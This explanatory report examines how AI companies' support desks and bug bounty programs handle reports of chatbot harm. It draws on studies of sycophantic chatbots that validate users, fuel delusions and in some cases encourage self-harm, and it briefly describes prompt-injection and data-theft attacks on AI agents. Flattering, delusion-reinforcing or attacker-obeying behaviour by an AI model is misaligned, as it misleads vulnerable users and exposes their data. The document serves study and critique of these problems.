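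A script has to suit everyone in the category, so it tends to be vague. A worker can add the insulin and the weeks by hand, but that takes time, whereas a model can add such details to every reply almost instantly. These details make the reply look more like the result of an investigation, even though they come from the customer.

This difference is too unreliable to identify the author of any one reply. Melanie Warrick, a Cursor customer, told Goldman that support had repeatedly sent her the same "canned, likely AI-generated response". If she was right that AI generated it, a model can be as repetitive as a script.

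The experiments on models don't show how much of the echo is due to AI, because they didn't compare models with support workers, who may also defer to confident customers and leave out hedges. Most likely, scripts and missing logs account for the vague sympathy, while models make detailed validation easier to write and so more common, though nobody has measured how much more common.

### Sending matched true and false reports

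Researchers could separate these causes by sending companies pairs of reports. Each pair would make the same complaint about two similar conversations, but the chatbot would have given dangerous advice in only one of them. If companies validated the true and false reports equally strongly, their replies would not indicate which reports were true.

Earlier research on models has used similar tests. Seo and colleagues used the same wording for correct and incorrect opinions. One benchmark that Yang and colleagues used takes a personal dispute from Reddit and retells it from the other party's side. A model counts as sycophantic if it tells both people they did nothing wrong. In a version for support replies, Doe and her ex-boyfriend would each report the other for harassment.

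The researchers could then change one thing at a time:

| Change | Result that would point to this cause |
|---|---|
| File the same report under another category | The sympathetic opening changes, so templates matter |
| Add "I believe" to the report | The reply still states the claim as fact, so paraphrase is dropping the hedge |
| Give the writer the log | False reports lose their validation, so the missing evidence was the problem |
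| Keep the log available but use a more sycophantic model | False reports regain their validation, so the model's training matters |
| Deduct quality points for unsupported claims | Validation falls after the team adjusts to the new score, so the old score encouraged it |
| Have workers answer with the same scripts and information | They validate false reports as often as the model does, so AI is not the main cause |

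The test could be fairly small if the difference were large. If a company validated 90% of true reports and 70% of false ones, about 62 of each would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference between 90% and 85% would take nearly 700 of each.

Outsiders would have trouble running this test honestly under OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on untruthful or unfounded reports. Fake reports about stalking or suicide could also delay help for a real person. A company could avoid these problems by testing its support agent on a private copy of the system and asking workers to answer the same practice reports.

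So far, no published test of this kind has turned up for an AI company's support replies. CCDH researchers came closest when they reported 20 harmful ChatGPT answers, but all the answers were real, and the researchers received only one reply, so they had nothing to compare it with.

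## What does a validating reply do to the person who receives it?

A man writes to an AI company that he and its chatbot have found a new law of physics, and support thanks him for a "remarkable finding". As with the reply to Allan Brooks, how much the thanks should change his mind depends on how often support thanks people who are wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this exact:

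posterior odds = prior odds × P(reply | claim true) / P(reply | claim false)

Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 5% probability is odds of 1 to 19. The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio, which is how often support sends this reply when the claim is true divided by how often it does so when the claim is false.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man gives himself a 5% chance of being right, and that support thanks 90% of people with real discoveries and 85% of people with mistaken ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 divided by 0.85, or about 1.06, so a thank-you should raise his estimate from 5% to about 5.3%. If he wrongly assumes that support is ten times as likely to thank someone with a real discovery as someone with a mistaken one, his estimate would rise to about 34%.

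The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The recipient is wrong only about how support usually replies, and he has no good way to find out because he sees only the reply sent to him.

The error grows if he writes again. After three such replies, counting each as separate tenfold evidence, he is 98% sure. At the true ratio he should be only 5.9% sure, and even that is too high, because copies of the same template are hardly separate evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes a similar pattern in conversations with chatbots. Users who believed they were being persecuted kept asking for the AI's opinion and treated each confirmation as proof, often over 30 to 50 exchanges or more.

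Checking the logs can nearly prove that a chatbot wrote that it was afraid of being switched off, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the chatbot felt fear. Someone who reads "we have confirmed your report" could easily think the company had confirmed both.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions of ChatGPT, reports that some users complained the chatbot's feedback meant nothing if it would validate any position. Only about 1.3% of the discussions raised this kind of distrust.

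### Hearing your own account back

When support restates a report in the company's voice, the reporter may take it for a second, independent account of what happened.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out what happens when a chatbot picks examples to fit what the user already believes. A perfectly rational user who doesn't know how the chatbot chose the examples becomes more and more confident but gets no closer to the truth.

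In one experiment, 557 people had to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone started with 2-4-6, and the rule was that all the numbers had to be even. A person who guessed "increases by two" might next see 8-10-12 and take it as confirmation. Among people who saw random sets of even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who got examples from an unmodified GPT-5.1. Over three rounds, average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100 with GPT-5.1 and fell by 56.8 points with the random sets.

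Wason's 2-4-6 task was a game with nothing at stake, and emailing a support desk isn't quite like it. But a reply that only repeats the report is worse evidence than the sequence 8-10-12, which did at least fit the game's rule.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated 100-round conversations between a chatbot and a rational user who starts out undecided. When the chatbot validated the user every time, and could invent evidence to do it, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of something false. Warning people might help, because simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic did much better. But when the chatbot validated them 10% to 50% of the time, they still became sure of something false more often than users of an impartial chatbot did. Above 50%, the flattery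 was obvious enough for them to discount.

If people read support replies in the same way, a company that checks some reports and answers others with only sympathy, in much the same words, could mislead people more than a company that validates everyone. This is a guess based on a simulation with no human subjects, and few reporters exchange 100 messages with a support desk.

### Experiments on people

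No experiment found so far tests how an AI company's support replies affect the people who receive them. The nearest evidence comes from studies of chatbots that flatter people who ask for advice or discuss politics.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments with 1,604 people. The version published in *Science* (2026) added a third experiment, bringing the total to 2,405 people. In two of the three, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the other experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o in a live, eight-round conversation.

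The table shows how far people who received validation differed from those who received disapproval, on a 7-point scale.

| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or machine-like replies | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labeled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

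Repair meant steps such as apologizing or changing one's behavior. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received validation. Validated participants also rated the replies higher in quality. In the live chat, they rated their chances of using the model again 13% higher.

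The experiment with labels is the most relevant to support, because reporters often can't tell whether a person or an AI wrote to them. AI had generated all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written them. The label made no significant difference to how validation affected people's judgment, even though they trusted the supposedly human replies more. So telling reporters that a model drafted a reply, which is worth doing for other reasons, might not stop the reply from persuading them. Validation had a larger effect on people who thought its source was objective, so a phrase such as "after careful review" might add to the effect if it makes support seem impartial.

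These experiments had no neutral condition. In the live chat, the researchers told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The gap of 1.04 points therefore combines the effects of validation and criticism. Cheng and colleagues also observed that people often took neutral replies as mild agreement. Some people who file safety reports might read even a bare acknowledgement that way, although this is less likely than with advice about a quarrel.

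*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one and reports milder effects than Cheng and colleagues found. In a study of 1,099 people, participants who had one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person in a conflict more than those who talked to the neutral one. Some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the disapproval in their comparison replies, although the two teams measured different things. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for users of the neutral one.

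One of the study's smaller results may matter more for reports of harm. Among 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A worried sister who gets a warm reply from support might likewise feel that someone is handling the problem and put off calling a doctor.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* separates one-sided facts from validation, two parts of flattery that support replies often mix. In three experiments with 3,285 people, short political conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain. The one-sided choice of facts caused this, while the validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. If the same holds for support, "we're so sorry" is fairly harmless, and the risk comes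 from factual statements like the "critical failure" that Brooks read about.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can cope with flattery. Its 1,500 participants made decisions such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and said beforehand which way they were leaning. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Even so, participants with opposite leanings ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who had no chat. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82% had predicted that they would end up further apart. A more sycophantic chatbot weakened this convergence but did not reverse it.

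Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the facts that come with it. Customers probably discount "your feedback is valuable", but a reply that only repeats the report has no facts to learn from. Most people will also report a stalker or a delusion to an AI company at most once in their lives, so they get no practice at judging what its replies mean.

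### When the reporter may be delusional

Most participants in these experiments were ordinary adults with ordinary disagreements. Much less is known about people who develop delusions while using chatbots. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as media reports, individual case reports and early observational data. "AI psychosis" is not a recognized diagnosis, and the reported cases mostly involve delusions and rarely hallucinations. A formal diagnosis could prompt doctors to ask about chatbot use and help researchers count cases, but it could also add stigma and imply a cause that hasn't been proven. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, suspects that the people affected were already close to serious mental illness (Craig, 2026, *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist. Here's Why*).

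*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) has the largest set of cases among these sources. It covers 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Forty-seven involved a belief that the AI was conscious, and 16 involved a scientific discovery. The accounts are unverified and come from people who chose to report harm, so they can't show how common such cases are or what caused them. The clinicians also agreed only moderately about who was delusional.

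Relatives, partners and other people close to the user wrote 90 of the accounts, and they mentioned a loss of insight far more often than users did. People have difficulty recognizing a delusion while they are in it, which helps explain why their messages can present it as a discovery.

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. Two of the 19 felt they had to take their discoveries to authorities such as the media or scientific institutions. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) used conversations from this research to compare statistical models, and one in which users and chatbots influenced each other's delusional messages fit much better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user. This supports a feedback loop but doesn't prove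 that the chatbot's messages caused the user's. For someone in such a loop, writing to the company may be a rare attempt to get an outside opinion, and a validating reply wastes it.

No formal clinical guideline found so far covers how a company should answer a message that may be delusional, but clinicians have described how they want chatbots to respond. Amandeep Jutla, another Columbia psychiatrist, told Craig that a chatbot should gently pause the conversation, explain that it is not a person or a therapist, and direct the user to a hotline or other help. Au Yeung and colleagues suggest that therapists could adapt cognitive behavioral therapy for psychosis, using exercises in which patients check what a chatbot told them against reality.

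Reassurance can harm the person who receives it. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) includes a simulated user with fears related to psychosis who keeps asking whether they are safe. The researchers test whether the chatbot offers endless reassurance, which leaves the delusion in place, or gently steers the user toward re-evaluating reality. "Don't worry, the people following you can't get into your house" is kind, but it also confirms the user's belief that people are following them.

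Support workers can separate a person's distress from their explanation of it, though they are not therapists and shouldn't attempt therapy by email. If a man writes that he hasn't slept for four days because ChatGPT is sending him coded warnings, a support worker can take his sleeplessness and fear seriously without agreeing that the warnings exist.

Moore and colleagues made a similar distinction when they labeled chatbots' responses to users in crisis, separating messages that acknowledged painful feelings from messages that helped the user act on them. After users expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots acknowledged the feelings in 66% of cases and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56%. In about 10%, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. After users expressed violent thoughts, chatbots acknowledged the feelings in 60% of cases but discouraged violence in only 17%.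 Sympathy is appropriate in both situations, but chatbots should also discourage the harm.

A single sentence can redirect a user and also reinforce their delusion. A rater working with Kirgis and colleagues noticed GPT-5 doing both at once because it had borrowed the user's vocabulary. A support worker would do the same by writing, "Please see a doctor about the strain your discovery has put on you."

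It is harder to say whether a reply should contradict the belief outright. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, chatbots that challenged people's political views made them less certain, but people saw those chatbots as highly biased. A man who already thinks experts are suppressing his work could take a blunt email from an AI company as further proof. However, political opinions are a poor guide to delusions. A reply can also withhold agreement without starting an argument, as the mathematician did by asking Brooks for proof.

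### What a cold reply can do

A dismissive reply can mislead people as badly as a validating one. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that a chatbot told her brother to stop taking his medication, because she saw the message only once, over his shoulder. Support tells her that what she described is expected behavior, as Cursor's bot told customers who may have run into a bug. Suppose also that support sends this reply to 80% of people whose reports are accurate and 85% of people whose reports are not. The reply should lower her confidence only to 58.5%. If she assumes the reply is ten times as likely when a report is inaccurate, her confidence will fall to 13%.

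At 13%, she may well drop the matter, and the company loses an accurate report about a dangerous answer. People who doubt their own memory or have no screenshot are the most likely to give up, while people with unshakable beliefs keep writing. A support desk that discourages everyone equally could therefore hear mostly from the people it should be most careful about agreeing with.

A cold reply may also hurt. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues analyzed, the most common consequence was social isolation (57%), and a third mentioned a relationship breaking down. Some of these people have few others to tell. Aisha Holder, a psychologist at Columbia, told Craig that much of the benefit of describing a problem comes from knowing that another person is listening. People who get a form letter or no reply lose that benefit.

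Psychologists use the term "institutional betrayal" for the further harm an organization does when it fails people who depend on it, for example by mishandling a report of abuse. The term seems to fit cases where someone reports a stalker to the company whose product the stalker is using. But no study found so far measures how a dismissive reply from an AI company affects the person who gets it, so the size of this harm is unknown. The experiments on flattery don't settle whether a validating or a dismissive reply is worse, because they rarely measured what happens to people who were right but weren't believed.

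People can find an answer less respectful and less satisfying when it puts accuracy first, even if it is meant to be respectful. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one version to judge claims on their merits while remaining respectful and helpful. On a separate test in which a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, this version was accurate 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the unmodified model. Participants still rated it less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the unmodified model.

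However, the two versions instructed to be sycophantic got no better ratings than the unmodified model, so a company could probably cut "remarkable" and "extremely serious" from its replies without annoying many people. The study gives less evidence about how much warmth the company could safely remove, because the unmodified model was already quite agreeable.

Warm replies can also discourage people later. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes some people who lost motivation and began to doubt their own work after realizing that their confidence rested on flattery. The same could happen to someone whose report was accurate. If Jane Doe learned that support calls every stalking report "extremely serious and troubling", she might reasonably conclude that nobody had believed her, or even read what she wrote.

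## Which reports do bug bounty and disclosure programs accept?

AI companies publish what counts as a flaw for their bug bounties and what proof they want, but these rules exclude most complaints about what a model says to people. If a security researcher reports a way into strangers' ChatGPT accounts, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within three business days, and its security team then investigates. The published rules also spare researchers much of the guesswork that Allan Brooks faced when he reported three weeks of delusion and got advice about his settings.

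### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's first bug bounty, in April 2023, did not cover the model's behavior. The company explained, "Model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program" (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program*, 2023). It partly reversed this policy on March 25, 2026, when it launched a Safety Bug Bounty for risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026).

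The new program mostly concerns AI agents, which can browse the web, open files and act on a user's accounts. One of the main risks is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page. A researcher who reports this must show that the hidden text makes a victim's agent do something harmful or leak private information at least 50% of the time. OpenAI also accepts reports about leaks of its own confidential information, ways around account bans, and agents that perform forbidden actions on its website at scale. If an agent causes other kinds of harm, the researcher must show that the harm is "plausible and material".

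OpenAI's program excludes jailbreaks, including serious ones as well as the trivial ones it gives as examples, such as getting the model to be rude. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". Under the program's rules, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI "cannot reward requests for general product improvements". A request to make ChatGPT less flattering would presumably be excluded for that reason, even though it might prevent more harm than most bug fixes.

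OpenAI pays for some jailbreaks in a private program on biological threats. In July, it doubled the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats the program's test (OpenAI, 2026). Researchers have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement.

Press reports mention several maximum rewards because OpenAI runs several programs. The best-supported maximum for the Safety Bug Bounty is $7,500, which appears in both SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* and Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*. Quinn also mentions a $100,000 maximum, which applies to the older Security Bug Bounty. OpenAI's announcement of the safety program gives no maximum, and the company sets each reward at its discretion.

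The three-day target for acknowledging a report comes from OpenAI's separate policy on technical vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2025). After the acknowledgement, the security team tries to validate the flaw, and OpenAI shares updates on the investigation when it has something worth sharing. The policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and other model behavior, and directs reports of those to "dedicated channels". The Safety Bug Bounty announcement sets no deadline for a first reply.

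The technical policy also covers coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately and the company fixes it before anyone publishes the details. OpenAI asks finders not to disclose the flaw while it works on a fix, and treats their reports as confidential. Once it has a fix, it agrees with the finder on when to publish.

### Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

Anthropic's public bounty rules, last changed in May 2026, require steps to reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules in good faith. The rules exclude jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to email to a separate mailbox. Its *Voluntary commitments* gives a different address for much the same kind of report. The rules make the three-day promise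 in the section about vulnerabilities and don't extend it to either mailbox.

Researchers must not tell anyone else that a flaw exists without Anthropic's written permission, and the rules set no date after which they can publish without it. Secrecy makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but less sense for an experience like Brooks's. His story gave nobody a method of attack, and publishing it got experts to read it, which OpenAI's support desk had not done.

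Like OpenAI, Anthropic has paid invited participants for jailbreaks. In May 2025, it offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks that could help someone build weapons of mass destruction (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

Google opened a dedicated program for AI flaws in October 2025, after paying researchers more than $430,000 for reports on its AI products under earlier rules. The program excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. But *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists harmful "rogue actions" among the flaws Google pays for and gives prompt injection as a possible cause. Both can be right if Google judges an attack by its effect. Google would then pay nothing for a report of hidden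 text that makes Gemini write something odd, but could pay a lot if the text makes Gemini send a user's files to a stranger. The top base reward is $20,000, and bonuses can raise it to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

Google still wants reports of jailbreaks and alignment issues, but it asks people to send them through the feedback tools inside its products, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. In Gemini, the tool is a button, and Google does not say whether users will get a reply. No source found so far gives a deadline for Google's replies to bounty reports.

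Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* pays $250 to $30,000 for security flaws that researchers can reproduce on the latest version. It asks them to include the conversation's ID number in the report, which they can display by typing a short command. Staff can use the number to look for the exact exchange instead of relying on the researcher's description. A support worker answering someone like Brooks could use a conversation ID in the same way.

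Microsoft accepts reports of harmful or false answers through the same portal, under the label "AI derived harm", but doesn't normally pay for them. For a short program in early 2026, it also told researchers that staff would redirect reports sent to the wrong program. Its Copilot rules tell researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's model, which Copilot uses, directly to OpenAI, but an ordinary user can't tell whether a dangerous answer came from the model or from Microsoft's instructions to it. OpenAI's bounties also exclude most dangerous answers.

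### Which of the four kinds of report fit?

| Kind of report | Could it earn a bounty? | Where else it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behavior that staff can reproduce | Rarely, unless it involves an agent or a security flaw | Anthropic's mailboxes, Google's feedback button, Microsoft's "AI derived harm" label, OpenAI's reporting tools |
| Psychological harm to a user | Almost never | The same routes, or the help chat |
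| Abuse by another user | No, unless the abuser exploited a flaw | Abuse and content forms |
| Claims of consciousness or a discovery | No | No route meant for them |

The CCDH researchers who got ChatGPT to suggest a 500-calorie diet had kept their prompts, the sort of evidence bounty programs ask for. Their best chance under the Safety Bug Bounty would have been the case-by-case clause, and they would have needed to suggest a specific fix, such as blocking very low-calorie meal plans for users who say they are children.

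Brooks could not have met the rules, because nobody can replay three weeks of conversation with the same person in the same state of mind, and no single fix would have prevented what happened. The program also requires any "victim" account to be the researcher's own test account. This protects real users from experiments, but OpenAI thereby designed the program around harm that researchers stage, while Brooks was reporting harm that had already happened to him.

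Jane Doe's report doesn't fit either, because by her account ChatGPT did what her ex-boyfriend asked. OpenAI could pay a researcher for showing how a banned user gets back in. Such a finding might have helped Doe, who wanted her ex-boyfriend kept out, but the bounty doesn't cover a report that a particular man is stalking someone.

The man who thinks he and a chatbot have found a new law of physics has no flaw to report. If he submitted his finding to a bounty portal, triage staff would probably close the report as not applicable. That reply would be blunt, but it wouldn't endorse his claim. Some claims about a model's inner life are harder to sort. OpenAI accepts reports of answers that reveal confidential information about its models' reasoning, so a user who believes ChatGPT has revealed such information could sincerely expect to qualify. OpenAI can check that claim against its own confidential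 information.

### What strict rules make possible

If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who tries it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once. For an answer that appears in 2% of runs, the reviewer would need about 150 tries to have a similar chance of seeing it.

The difference matters even more after a repair. Suppose the attack fails ten times in a row after OpenAI changes something. If it used to work half the time, there was only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten straight failures without a repair, so the change almost certainly had an effect. If it used to work 2% of the time, that chance was 82%, and the reviewer would need about 340 failures in a row to be equally confident. A high threshold therefore lets a small team honestly tell a reporter that a flaw was real and is now fixed.

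The 50% threshold also leaves out some dangerous flaws. If an attacker hides instructions on a web page that a million agents read, a method that works 2% of the time hijacks 20,000 of them. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* calls the requirement "far too high of a burden" because a terrorist group would need only one successful jailbreak.

OpenAI's announcement applies the requirement only to prompt injection and data theft, though the post treats it as if it applied to every safety report. The post also quotes a more flexible rule, under which OpenAI's program accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if their effects are serious and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. A researcher with an attack that works 2% of the time could run it 500 times and submit the ten or so successes with their logs. This seems a fair compromise for professionals,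 though few ordinary users could run such a test.

OpenAI hasn't said how many attempts its reviewers make, which matters for attacks near the threshold. If they make ten, an attack that works 50% of the time has a 38% chance of succeeding fewer than five times and failing the test. One that works 30% of the time has a 15% chance of passing.

Some bounty rules don't suit problems that depend on chance. Anthropic rewards only the first report of a flaw and treats later ones as duplicates, which makes sense when every report results from the same faulty line of code. But if 40 people report that a chatbot told them to stop taking their medication, the 39 later reports are the best evidence of how often it happens.

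A company can also use different tests to decide which reports to pay for and which to read. Payment needs strict rules because people dispute it. Microsoft's "AI derived harm" label suggests that a company can refuse to pay for a report and still look at it, although Microsoft doesn't explain what happens to those reports.

### How much has OpenAI paid?

According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, OpenAI's safety program had rewarded six reports, and the average payment over the latest three months was $250, the program's minimum. No other source found so far confirms either number. Quinn's article, published a few days after the public launch, reported two rewards averaging $500, which is consistent with a later count of six. If the later average covers only the four rewards after those two, the program had paid about $2,000 in total. At the time of Quinn's article, the older security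 program had rewarded 417 reports.

The post's July 2025 start date for the program is more doubtful, because OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that it was launching the program "today". OpenAI may have tested the program privately first, which would also explain how two researchers could have earned rewards within days of the launch, but no source found so far mentions a private phase.

How six rewards look depends heavily on the period they cover. The post gives the reward in OpenAI's biological program as $25,000, so it was probably written before the increase on July 9, 2026. If so, OpenAI had rewarded six reports in at most 15 weeks since the public launch, or in up to a year since July 2025.

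Six rewards is a small number either way. The post's author thinks the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but suggests that too few people may know about the program or that OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly to save money. The number of rejected reports would help decide between these explanations. Six rewards from 20 reports would suggest that hardly anyone had heard of the program, while six from 2,000 would suggest either very strict judging or very poor reports. The author complains that OpenAI doesn't reveal what it has rejected or why, and wants companies to publish real examples of accepted and rejected reports.

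### Reports sent to the wrong team

On October 25, 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way for an attacker to steal a user's private data through Claude. He submitted the report through HackerOne, which hosts Anthropic's bug bounty. Anthropic closed it an hour later as out of scope, according to *Claude Pirate* (2025), a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers* reports that Anthropic had classified the flaw as a "model safety issue" rather than a "security vulnerability".

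By October 30 Anthropic had reversed its decision. It confirmed that flaws of this kind were in scope, said it should not have closed the report, and blamed a "process hiccup". No source found so far shows whether a person or software closed the report.

The mistake is understandable because the theft depended on Claude doing what an attacker wanted, which makes it both a model behavior problem and a security hole. Whoever labels the report in the first hour largely decides what happens to it, because under Anthropic's current rules a report of a security hole can earn a reward and an acknowledgement within three days, while a report of a behavior problem goes to a mailbox.

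Wrongly rejecting a report can also make a flaw public too early, since a researcher who is told that something isn't a vulnerability has little reason to keep it secret. Rehberger added Anthropic's reversal to his post as an update, so he had probably published the details before the reversal. He also had a blog that technology journalists read, and the sister of a ChatGPT user usually has no such way to get a closed report reopened.

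Another researcher describes a much longer wait in *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude*, which covers 94 days of dealings with the company in 2026. Anthropic allegedly missed its three-day deadline by about four business days. In its first reply, it called the report "feedback and thoughtful suggestions", and in its second, it said it had forwarded the matter to a security team. The researcher never got an answer from the mailbox for model safety issues.

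This account is one-sided and unconfirmed, and the reported flaw may not have been real. Still, the first reply has a common defect, because it called the report "thoughtful", which suggests that somebody had considered it, but classed it as "feedback", which nobody needed to test. If Anthropic never answered the message sent to the mailbox, as the account says, it broke no promise, because it doesn't commit to answering messages sent there.

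OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams both sort incoming reports and can pass them to each other, so a researcher who picks the wrong program doesn't have to start again. OpenAI hasn't said how often the teams transfer reports or whether any get lost on the way. The arrangement covers only the two bounties. No published rule found so far requires OpenAI to send a rejected bounty report about a suicidal user to someone who can help, or to pass a real security flaw reported in the help chat to the bounty team.

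### What AI-written reports did to curl

Bounty programs have also had to cope with reports written by AI. The best record comes from curl, a free data-transfer tool used in phones, cars and televisions. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, has published years of figures on the security reports the project receives.

The curl project began paying for reports in April 2019. It received 477 over the next five and a half years, according to posts collected with Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. About 15% described real vulnerabilities, 19% ordinary bugs and 65% neither. The team typically replied within an hour and took about a day and a half to decide whether a report was right.

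In 2025 the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities fell below 5%. By July, Stenberg judged that about a fifth of the year's submissions were "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model, and he suspected that many of the others also involved AI. Three or four people spent half an hour to three hours each on every report, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours. Some of them had only about three hours a week for curl. For each real vulnerability, the team would have spent roughly 10 to 80 hours at the old success rate and 30 to 240 hours at 5%.

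Stenberg tried several remedies. According to the Linux news site LWN, he added a question asking reporters whether they had used AI, but people stopped admitting it after three or four reports. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked a little. He also considered charging a fee, but thought the system would be hard to run and would keep out some people with real findings.

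Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. It returned to HackerOne in March, still without rewards. Stenberg had told people in his post to keep sending reports through GitHub or by email, although Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes the time away from HackerOne as a one-month hiatus.

In April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that worthless reports were no longer a problem. According to daily.dev's summary of the post, the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities had returned to 15% to 16%, and nearly every report showed signs of AI assistance.

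Curl removed its rewards at about the same time as the AI tools and the platform changed, so it's unclear from curl's experience how much each contributed to solving the problem. Stenberg had suspected that the rewards were a big part of it, but figures from HackerOne had already given reason for doubt, because Ruby, Node and Rails, other open-source projects that paid for reports, had seen no similar rise. He mainly credits better AI tools for the improvement, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

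The team's workload didn't fall either. *curl up 2026 summary* (Stenberg, 2026) describes curl getting more than one report a day by late May, about double the 2025 rate and four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on them, and his wife had told him she was worried about his hours. The project had a record 12 confirmed vulnerabilities waiting for its next release, with half the release cycle still to go. An AI company that made it much easier to submit good reports about model behavior should expect a similar workload and would need to hire people to read them.

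### Using AI to sort the reports

Curl was hit unusually hard, but bug bounty platforms have also received many more reports. HackerOne's submissions rose 76% in the year to March 2026, according to AI Directory's *AI generated bug reports overwhelm bug bounty programs*. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rejected only a steady five or six reports a month in 2025, less than a tenth of the total, according to *AI slop and fake reports are exhausting some security bug bounties*.

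HackerOne introduced Hai Triage, an AI-assisted triage service, in 2025. According to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*, it has since added "agentic validation capabilities" to help companies process large numbers of AI-generated findings. Mozilla's reviewers had decided against AI filters because they feared losing real bugs. Their caution seems reasonable, since no source found so far gives the share of genuine reports that HackerOne's tools reject.

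Bugcrowd, which hosts OpenAI's bounties, opposes rejecting reports merely because AI helped to write them. Bugcrowd's *Sloptimism is breaking any system built on human validation* explains that software can't reliably identify AI-written text and that some of the best researchers now use AI well. Bugcrowd wants to filter out "volume without substance" and asks researchers to test a finding from start to finish before submitting it. Anthropic's bounty rules similarly let researchers use AI if they have checked the flaw and can demonstrate it, but Anthropic may close AI-written reports that are false or purely theoretical.

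If a report includes a demonstration, an AI triage tool has an advantage over an AI support agent because the tool could run the demonstration on a copy of the software to see whether it works. A support agent with only an angry email has nothing comparable to run. The nearest equivalent would be to open the conversation log, using something like Microsoft's conversation ID.

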